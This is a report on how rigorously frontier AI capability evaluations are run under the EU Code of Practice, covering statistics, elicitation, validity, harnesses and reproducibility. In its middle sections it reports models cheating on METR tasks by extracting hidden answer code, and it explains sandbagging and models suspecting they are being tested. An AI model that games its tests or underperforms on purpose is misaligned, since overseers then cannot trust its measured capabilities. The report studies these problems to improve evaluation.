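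When two models take the same test, analysts can compare them more precisely by looking at the questions on which their results differ. Suppose model A answers 140 of 200 questions correctly and model B answers 150. If analysts treat these as separate samples, B's lead is 5 percentage points, give or take 9. But suppose the models' results differ on only 20 questions, of which B gets 15 right and A gets 5. The other 180 questions do not help to separate the models. Comparing results question by question reduces the margin of error on the lead to about 4 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would happen about 4% of the time.

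*A Statistical Approach to LLM Evaluation* recommends both corrections, along with power analysis to choose the number of questions. They are standard in other fields, but *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a tutorial from a 2025 machine learning conference, argues that many evaluations lack the statistics needed to support their conclusions.

Pairing cannot make a very small result reliable. In the hospital case, the company halved its estimate of a gang's chance of a working exploit partly because testers' successes fell from 3 tasks to 1 after it restricted access. Even if no other task's result changed, only two tasks differed, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance, as two coin tosses do.

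### Differences that could explain a result

A confounding variable is something that changes along with the thing under study and could explain the result. In AISI's graph of steps completed against computing budget, the average for Claude Opus 4.5 covers 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only 5 runs beyond that. If those five runs happened to do better than the others, the curve would jump at 10 million tokens even if the larger budget made no difference. AISI marks this point on the graph so that readers can allow for the change in the number of runs.

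Another common confounder is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and chances to retry. If the higher-scoring model also has a better harness, nobody can tell how much of its lead comes from the model itself. When METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, expanded its tasks and changed its testing software, it addressed this problem by retesting models under the new setup.

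The Code's suggestion to vary individual parts of a test serves a similar purpose. If the hospital company's model scores 30% with one wording of the instructions and 45% with another, the company should report both figures.

The people who grade answers or set the human baseline can introduce errors too. A grader who knows which answers come from the new model may mark them differently. The Code suggests hiding this information from graders or reporting how far they agree. For its comparisons with people, AISI timed experts on just over a third of its cyber tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI models reliably.

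### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that developers have widely used to measure how well models write code. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5% of the 138, the automatic tests required the solution to be written in a particular way, for example with a function name that the problem never mentions, and so rejected many correct solutions.

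The 59.4% is 82 problems, about 16% of the full set. If no model could pass these 82 legitimately, the highest score a model could legitimately reach would be about 84%, and a much higher score would suggest that the model had seen the answers. The audit did not cover the other 362 problems, so it could not show how many faults they have. Because OpenAI looked at problems the model often failed, it was likely to find tests that reject good solutions but miss most tests that accept bad ones, which would mostly be among the problems the model appeared to solve.

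SWE-bench Verified was also contaminated, meaning that material from the test had got into models' training data. A model that could solve 60% of the problems unaided and had memorised the answers to a random quarter of all the problems would score 70%. Test designers can make such leaks less likely by putting a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers look for the string and nobody copies the answers without it.

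Faulty tasks lower scores and contamination raises them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. OpenAI encouraged developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken as well.

### A scoring rule that decides the result

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic harness (METR, 2026). METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

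| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The interval in the first row spans only a factor of eight because it does not include uncertainty about the rule itself.

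Each rule rests on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so that rule is not neutral either. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

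For a risk analysis, counting cheating as failure may be the least cautious choice, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the full task. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. The original transcripts are still useful, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown some of the skills that matter for cyber offence.

Testers often discover cheating only when they read what the model did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier METR test in which GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Reading a sample may not be enough. If 2% of runs contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no cheating at all.

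### Elicitation

Elicitation is technical work to bring out the full range of what a model can do. If testers put too little effort into it, the model's score is too low, and a larger sample does not correct it. Suppose the hospital company's model could solve 48% of exploit tasks with good tools but solves 30% with the company's tools. Testing it on 5,000 tasks would narrow the margin of error to about one percentage point, but the estimate would still be about 30%.

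The computing budget alone can change a test result substantially. According to OpenAI's playbook, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on AISI's simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. OpenAI concludes that a score is only a lower bound when performance is still rising, and it calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure.

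AISI nevertheless limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so that it can compare models over the years. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit leads it to understate what the models can do. The results are suitable for tracking progress, but a provider should not use them to show that its model is below a risk tier.

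Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its testers. The techniques the Code lists include more computing power, better tools, improved instructions and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Testers must match both the skill of the relevant attackers and the way people are expected to use the model. If the hospital company plans to sell the model inside a coding assistant with network access, or knows that customers use similar models that way and cannot rule out the same use of its own, a test without such tools is inadequate. Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower the score.

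The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what developers report. Its examples include flexible token limits in cyber tests and "pass@5" results in tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. Under pass@5, a model passes a task if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model with a 20% chance of success on each has a 67% chance of passing. Which figure is fairer depends on the scenario. A gang that can check immediately whether an exploit works can keep trying, but someone following a laboratory procedure may not know which of five answers is correct.

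The cost of an attempt matters for the same reason. If an exploit works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs 20 euros, a success costs 1,000 euros on average, which a ransomware gang can easily afford.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the hospital company's model can solve 24 of the 50 tasks but deliberately fails 9 of those 24. It scores 30%, below the 40% tier, instead of 48%. Unlike ordinary under-elicitation, sandbagging may cause the largest errors in the tests that decide whether the company can release the model. Better tools would not correct these errors, and repeated runs might produce the same low score.

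OpenAI reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. Apollo put the model in situations where it understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model still answered almost every question correctly. But its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these cases, and in none of the comparison cases. The scores are reassuring about this model in this setup, but less so because it suspected a test so often.

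Fine-tuning can help uncover sandbagging, because training on correct solutions may bring out a skill the model had held back. If the score rises far more than a small amount of training could explain, the earlier score probably understated the model's ability. Deciding this takes judgement, since nobody knows exactly how much a model should learn from a given number of examples.

### Planning a test in stages

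In May 2025, two months before the Commission published the Code, the research institute RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, which compiles practices for making tests more rigorous. Some apply to benchmarks or uplift studies, and others to many kinds of test. The report draws on fields such as statistics, psychology, economics and biology, and sorts its suggestions into four stages: design, implementation, execution and documentation. Its three aims match the three components of rigour in the Code. An earlier RAND paper, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), also included portability.

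At the design stage, the hospital company's team might decide what claim the test should support, calculate how many tasks it needs and write down how it will score cheating. During implementation, it would build the tasks, have engineers solve each one to prove it can be solved, and add canary strings. During execution, it would repeat the runs, vary the instructions and read the transcripts. In the documentation, it would record the budget, the tools, the number of refusals and every run it excluded, with reasons.

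The order matters because a team that already knows its results can choose a convenient rule. With METR's data, a company could have decided afterwards to count cheating as failure if it was eager to release its model, or as success if it was eager to impress investors. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which draws on RAND's suggestions among other sources, therefore places plan registration in the design stage. It also puts pilot runs and baseline calibration before the main test.

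### Rigour and release schedules

Developers can object that all this takes too long. Running 42 attempts on each of two versions, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would use 8.4 billion tokens to answer one question about one simulated network. By the time the testers finish, the developer may have a newer version that gives different results, as happened with Mythos Preview. The Code's guideline of at least 20 business days is long for a company that updates its models every few weeks.

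Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, argue that the effort put into an evaluation can depend on the risk. EU law requires a measure to be suitable for its aim, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not excessive for what it achieves. They propose starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

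In the example, the first test is HonestCyberEval, which shows the model the code that contains the flaws. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. If the model succeeds, the regulator could ask for BountyBench, which has more realistic tasks but costs more to set up, or CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

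This answers much of the objection, because most of the effort would go to the models that need it. But a failure on the first test should end the process only if the model really can't do the tasks. A model that fails because of a poor harness, a refusal or sandbagging would wrongly be spared the harder tests. The first round should therefore use easy tasks, and a reasonable number of them, without cutting back on elicitation. Even if a model fails all of 50 tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a method for deciding how much information is enough.

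Testers can also start before the final version is ready. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI asks developers for enough time to test rigorously and raises the option of testing an earlier model as a stand-in. Most of the work of building tasks and fixing bugs would carry over to the final version, but the scores might not. Epoch AI puts the early version of Mythos Preview close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, well below the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners. A provider that tests an earlier model should at least repeat the decisive tests on the version it intends to release.

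## External validity: what a test says about the world

Suppose the hospital company has repeated its tests on the final version, and 30% is the correct score for the 50 exploit tasks. Each task gives the model one program with one flaw, whereas a hospital runs hundreds of programs and has staff who may notice an intruder. The score's external validity is the extent to which it holds for real hospitals.

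The Code's glossary, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines externally valid tests as those whose results can serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is. A test may therefore be artificial if the provider knows and records the differences. The definition covers only the model's behaviour, and the harm that follows also depends on other people. For example, the number of hospitals that lose their records also depends on what the gangs attacking them and the staff defending them do.

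### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its designers say it measures. The Code does not list it as a separate part of rigour. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from external validity. In that paper, construct validity concerns whether an outcome captures a real skill, such as coding competence, or only a proxy that is easy to score, while external validity concerns the people, tasks and settings to which a result extends. Construct validity can fail because a test covers only part of the skill, or because something else, such as fluent or wordy answers, raises the score.

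Suppose a set of 100 biology questions is meant to show whether a model could help a novice in the laboratory. Eighty test textbook facts, and 20 test troubleshooting of failed experiments. Model A answers 76 of the factual questions and 4 of the troubleshooting questions correctly, scoring 80%. Model B answers 56 and 16 correctly, scoring 72%. A company that restricts models scoring above 75% would restrict A and release B, although B correctly answers four times as many troubleshooting questions, which cover what a novice cannot look up.

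The designers could improve construct validity by dropping the 80 factual questions, but a problem of external validity would remain. A specialist wrote the other 20 and described each failed experiment in the correct terms with the relevant details. A novice looking at a cloudy flask may not know that the cloudiness matters and so may never ask about it.

### From a score to a risk

To get from its test score to a statement about risk, the hospital company needs five premises:

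1. The test measures the ability to write exploits.
2. The testers brought out all of that ability.
3. That ability is what holds the gangs back.
4. The model behaves in use as it did in the test.
5. Defences stay as they are.

A low score is reassuring only if the gangs cannot profit from some other ability of the model, such as finding backup servers. If some other obstacle stops the gangs, a high score is not alarming.

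### What benchmarks measure

The strongest reason to doubt that a test measures the right ability is that its designers may never have checked. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviews 445 articles from leading conferences to see how designers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. It warns that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and policies, and offers designers a checklist.

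*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts two long-established checks from psychology to 56 AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should rank models in much the same order (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should not (discriminant validity). If, across many models, two hacking benchmarks correlate at 0.6 with each other but each correlates at 0.8 with a mathematics benchmark, both seem to reflect something they share with mathematics, perhaps general capability. A high score on either is then weak evidence of hacking skill in particular.

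*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that people need a reliable estimate of a capability, and that many imperfect benchmarks might together provide one if analysts apply the formal models that psychologists use. Combining benchmarks reduces errors that differ from one benchmark to the next. If ten benchmarks are each off by about 10 points at random, their average is off by only about 3. But if all ten use written questions, and written questions overstate practical help by 10 points, the average also overstates it by 10 points.

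### Which risks the common benchmarks cover

A benchmark can also be valid for something the Code does not cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six widely used benchmarks, with 194,955 questions in total, against the capabilities and propensities in the Code. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled every question, and its labels agreed well with those that human experts had given to a sample of 597. The paper then identified which labels bear on each of the four specified risks.

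| Specified risk | Questions under all related labels | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 17 on such weapons and materials |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 5 on autonomy; none on evading oversight, self-replication or automating AI research |

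The counts in the middle column are generous. About 94% of the total for manipulation comes from questions on bias and on "hallucination", the tendency to state falsehoods as fact. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, where the judge counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination because a model might get them wrong. For loss of control, 813 of the 844 questions are labelled "misalignment", and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories, which a model can have and still resist being shut down.

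The small counts are unreliable. If the judge had mislabelled only 1 question in 1,000, it would have made 195 errors, far more than the 48 questions on cyber skills and weapons combined. A question can also have several labels, so the totals in the middle column may count some questions twice. The zeros look more reliable, since exam questions are unlikely to test self-replication.

The study shows that a provider could not satisfy the Code by reporting scores on popular general benchmarks, but it does not show that providers neglect cyber offence or weapons. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not examine specialist hacking tests such as Cybench, and they acknowledge that companies also commission confidential evaluations. Their categories also differ slightly from those in the final Code, with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities instead of 14 and 10.

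### Skilled testers and unskilled attackers

Testers may bring out too little of a model's ability, as the previous section discussed, or more than an attacker would. A specialist tester knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and tries again, while an amateur attacker may do none of these. The Code sets attackers' skill as the minimum for testers, so a cautious provider will go beyond it.

A score obtained by specialists may therefore overstate what amateurs can do with the model today. It may still be a fair estimate of what amateurs could do next year, because someone can package the specialists' method so that others can use it. In the hospital case, a single free program did this in two months.

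### What holds an attacker back

Help with one step of an attack matters most when attackers usually fail at that step. If a gang already writes a convincing fraudulent email 90% of the time, perfect help with the email would raise the whole attack's chance of success by only a ninth. If the gang gets a working exploit 1% of the time, help that raises this to 10% would make the whole attack ten times as likely to succeed.

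Biologists raise a similar objection to question sets about weapons. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice, such as how to keep a culture sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. If novices fail because they lack this knowledge, a model that answers every written question correctly may not help them much. An uplift study can test this objection directly.

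### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory at the time. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience in the Boston area, 81% of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models beforehand.

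The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

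Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would be without AI.

The interval is so wide because only nine of the 153 people succeeded. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. Wilson's formula gives a range for the true success rate of about 2% to 13% with AI and about 3% to 15% without it. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, and specialists and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. The trial had low statistical power at the much lower rates that occurred. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial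 of this size would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

Results for the individual tasks tend to favour the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. That meets the usual 5% standard, but the team ran four such comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. With four independent comparisons and no real effect, at least one would meet the standard about 19% of the time. Kelly and colleagues recommend a limit of 0.5% for new causal claims, and none of these differences in success rate meets it.

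After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined all five tasks in one statistical model. The model uses data from all the tasks to estimate the effect on each one, and allows for differences in skill between participants. The estimated success rate on a typical task of this kind is 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. (The interval for the core sequence has the same upper end but comes from a different calculation.) The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

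An analyst should not multiply the 1.42 across the steps of a risk model. Doing so for three tasks would give a factor of almost 2.9, but the team's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35.

A provider would be wrong to read even this as "no effect", because the range is wide enough to change a decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 groups of novices each have a 1% chance per year of completing a dangerous project without AI. The yearly chance that at least one succeeds is 18%. Multiplying each group's chance by 0.74 lowers that chance to 14%, and multiplying it by 2.62 raises it to 41%.

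The trial also offers evidence on why good benchmark results did not lead to success in the laboratory. Participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the AI models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although participants who used the models more did not do measurably better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that a lack of practical skill was part of the obstacle.

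Better models may reduce one of these obstacles more than the other. Wrong sequences are model errors, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools specialised in biology already make fewer of them. Participants' poor manual skill is harder for a better model to fix. The trial cannot show how much either obstacle has shrunk since. Most of its models were available by June 2025, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. The team warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate, and a provider could not reasonably cite it to show that a model from late 2026 is safe.

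The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. But they worked alone, for four hours a day, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, limits that a determined group would not accept.

### Behaviour in use

Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, as GPT-5.5 appeared to in 52% of Apollo's sandbagging cases.

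Even if a model behaves the same way everywhere, tests can miss rare behaviour because they cover far fewer conversations than public use does. If a model does something dangerous in 1 conversation out of 100,000, testers who run 10,000 conversations have a 90% chance of never seeing it. In 10 million conversations with the public, it would happen about 100 times.

Tests also tend to leave out the user. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count showing that, by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people and AI interact. The figure is old, but the gap matters particularly for harmful manipulation, because a test of single answers can hardly show how months of conversation affect a person's beliefs.

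### Defences that change

The hospital company's testers obtained a working exploit in 3 of 50 tasks with the model's safeguards on, and in 15 with them off. If someone publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, the first figure could quickly rise to 15. Under the Code, providers should therefore consider how likely their safeguards are to strengthen or weaken.

Defences outside the company change too. Software makers can use the same model to find flaws before the gangs do, and if they repair half of the exploitable ones in time, the gangs' chances may fall by about half. But if hospitals install the repairs slowly, the gangs may learn from the published repairs where to look. Testing the model cannot show which effect is larger. The Code lists the balance between attack and defence as a separate source of risk, so a provider should at least state what it assumes about patching and revisit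 that assumption when the facts change.

### Capability triggers and safety benchmarks

If capability scores alone are such weak evidence of harm, regulators might add tests that look for harmful behaviour directly. Vanschoren (2025) proposes such tests in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The study concerns how to decide which models count as posing systemic risk, a step that comes before risk analysis. It refers to the third draft of the Code and does not represent the Commission's position.

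Vanschoren argues that a very capable model is not necessarily dangerous, and that a model behind the frontier may still help with a cyber-attack. He would therefore combine a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for particular harms. To limit costs, he would reserve the most demanding safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or that providers intend for high-risk uses.

The tools for this are uneven. One survey he cites lists 144 safety evaluations, but many cover a very narrow topic, and many contain AI-written questions, which can be unreliable. He considers tests for cybersecurity risks fairly mature and tests for harmful manipulation still at an early stage. Because fixed tests miss harms that nobody foresaw, he also wants red-teaming by human experts and monitoring after release.

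The proposal addresses a real weakness of capability scores but has two weaknesses of its own. First, a model that is behind the frontier but unusually good at hacking would meet neither condition for the demanding tests if its provider sold it as an ordinary writing assistant. Second, the two triggers may overlap more than they seem to. Prandi and colleagues cite research finding that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. When it does, a second trigger adds work but little new information. Regulators could check discriminant validity first, and keep only the safety benchmarks whose results they could not have predicted from capability scores.

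### The case for an evaluation science

Weidinger and colleagues argue that the field needs a science of evaluation as well as better benchmarks. This would include testable theories, instruments that researchers refine over time, and institutions to pay for the work. They draw on older industries. Car safety at first meant correcting drivers, then expanded to include seat belts and car design, and later the protection of pedestrians and cyclists, so what engineers measured changed as they learned. In medicine, a database of reported side effects helped reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and adjusted dosage advice for boys and young men.

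They want AI tests and real-world experience to inform each other in the same way. If monitoring shows that users often misunderstand working code, for example, testers should start to measure how readable a model's code is. Such testing takes money and computing time. In 2022, one run of HELM, a broad set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models cost 38,000 dollars in fees for the commercial models and used 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

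The comparison with cars and medicines has limits because engineered epidemics, unlike crashes and side effects, are not common enough to count. A general-purpose model also has no fixed use, and its provider may replace it before a long study ends.

The approach is already practical for steps short of catastrophe. Two months after release, outside evaluators using an ordinary account solved 9 of the hospital company's 50 tasks, while its own testers had solved 1. A single comparison could be a fluke, but a company that recorded the gap for each of its next ten models would know how far its tests usually fall short and could set its safety margin accordingly.

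## Reproducibility and independent review

When the hospital company reports that its model exploited 15 of 50 flaws, the AI Office must either trust that figure or check it. Reproducibility, the third part of scientific rigour in the Code, is meant to make such checks possible. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's edition defines it as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same input data, computational techniques, code and evaluation conditions, so that others can validate, reproduce or improve on them. A provider might demonstrate it through peer review, by having an independent third party reproduce its results, or by securely giving the AI Office its test data, code and documentation.

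### Rerun, rebuild or try another method

The simplest check is to rerun the test with the same tasks, code and model version, though the score may still change by chance. Suppose the model always solves 10 of the 50 tasks, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 10 and never solves the rest. It will average 15, and about 98% of reruns will score between 12 and 18. A score of 13 is consistent with the company's result, while a score of 23 suggests that something in the setup has changed.

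Rerunning a test repeats any mistakes in it. If the scoring program accepts exploits that don't work, everyone who runs the test will get the same inflated score.

An outside team could find that mistake by rebuilding the test from its description, with its own code and 50 new tasks. Chance then matters more because the tasks also differ. If the model can solve 30% of all such tasks, and the tasks are unrelated, it will usually solve between 9 and 21 of the new ones. If it solved only 4, the team would know there was a problem but not where. The original test may be faulty, or the description may leave out something important, such as the number of attempts allowed.

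The company could also test the same conclusion by another method, giving people with a gang's level of skill a set of exploits to write, half of them with the model and half without. Such a trial would share few of the weaknesses of the 50 tasks. The Boston trial with novices shows why using a different method matters. It found that good answers on paper did little for success in the laboratory, which nobody could have discovered by rerunning a written biology test.

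Read strictly, the Code's definition covers only a company's rerun of its own test. This is the least informative of these checks, but if the company cannot get the same score twice, a different score from someone else is hard to interpret. The Code also requires providers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, but rerunning a test years later would need the old model version too.

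### One model, two scores

A rerun has to match the conditions of the original test, including the harness, which is the software around the model. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

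The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
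|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. At equal effort, changing the harness changes the score by between 35.9 and 80.5 percentage points. Astra scores higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100.

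OpenAI had investigated the cause two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

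OpenAI recommends that people comparing models use these settings, because its products use them. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, and since the experiment covered only its own model, it does not show whether competitors' models would gain as much. But the argument is sound for risk analysis, because the Code requires testers to match the way people are expected to use a model, and OpenAI's customers get a model that remembers its reasoning. A provider that used the 62.7% score to show that Astra is below some risk tier would understate what its customers can do with the model.

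The Standard harness has an advantage for comparing companies because nobody has tuned it for one model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems right because they measure different things.

Comparisons between models can mislead when scores are reported without the harness used to obtain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and GPT-5.6 Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. Astra scores about 8 times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol when both use the Standard harness, but almost 13 times as high in the mixed comparison.

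### What a report must state

A bare "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" cannot be compared with anything. In its playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI proposes that reports state, as far as security allows:

- the claim that the test is meant to support, such as a comparison between models, an estimate of the most a model can do, or the strength of its safeguards;
- enough about the tasks for readers to see which skills they require;
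- the model, its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards;
- the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and money;
- the methods used to bring out the model's abilities;
- the checks for cheating, leaked answers, refusals and deliberate underperformance, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

The first item determines how to read the others. A team that wants to know which of two models is better should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To find out what a model can do at its best, the team should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build. If it compares two models, each with its own optimised setup, it should say that it is comparing whole systems.

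The set of tasks belongs on the list too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the main leaderboard, both with the official harness, so someone who knew only which harness was used might mistake the difference for progress.

### What the AI Office receives

Under the Code, most of this information goes into the Model Report. The provider describes the model, its versions, how people use it and how it is supposed to behave, including its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything). The provider also explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margins it used and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It reports every evaluation result relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any comparison with people. The report also covers the safeguards, plans for developing the model over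 the next six months, and developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a much cheaper training method.

For each relevant evaluation, the provider must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, the provider cannot pick the most reassuring ones. It must also include any other runs that matter for understanding a risk.

Five samples show a reader what the test looks like but are too few to find faults reliably. If the model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random runs would contain no cheating 59% of the time. A reviewer would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and probably should when a model's release depends on the test.

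The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A provider that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. Providers publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards.

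This arrangement depends on the AI Office having staff who can use what it receives, including engineers who can run a company's test code. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### Who does the testing

Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The Code lists several indicators of this expertise: a doctorate or recognised publications, experience designing an established test method, or three years of relevant work. Teams also need enough computing power and engineering support, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and adequate time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time.

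A provider must have independent external evaluators, as well as its own team, test the model for each systemic risk. External evaluators are not required if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if the provider cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

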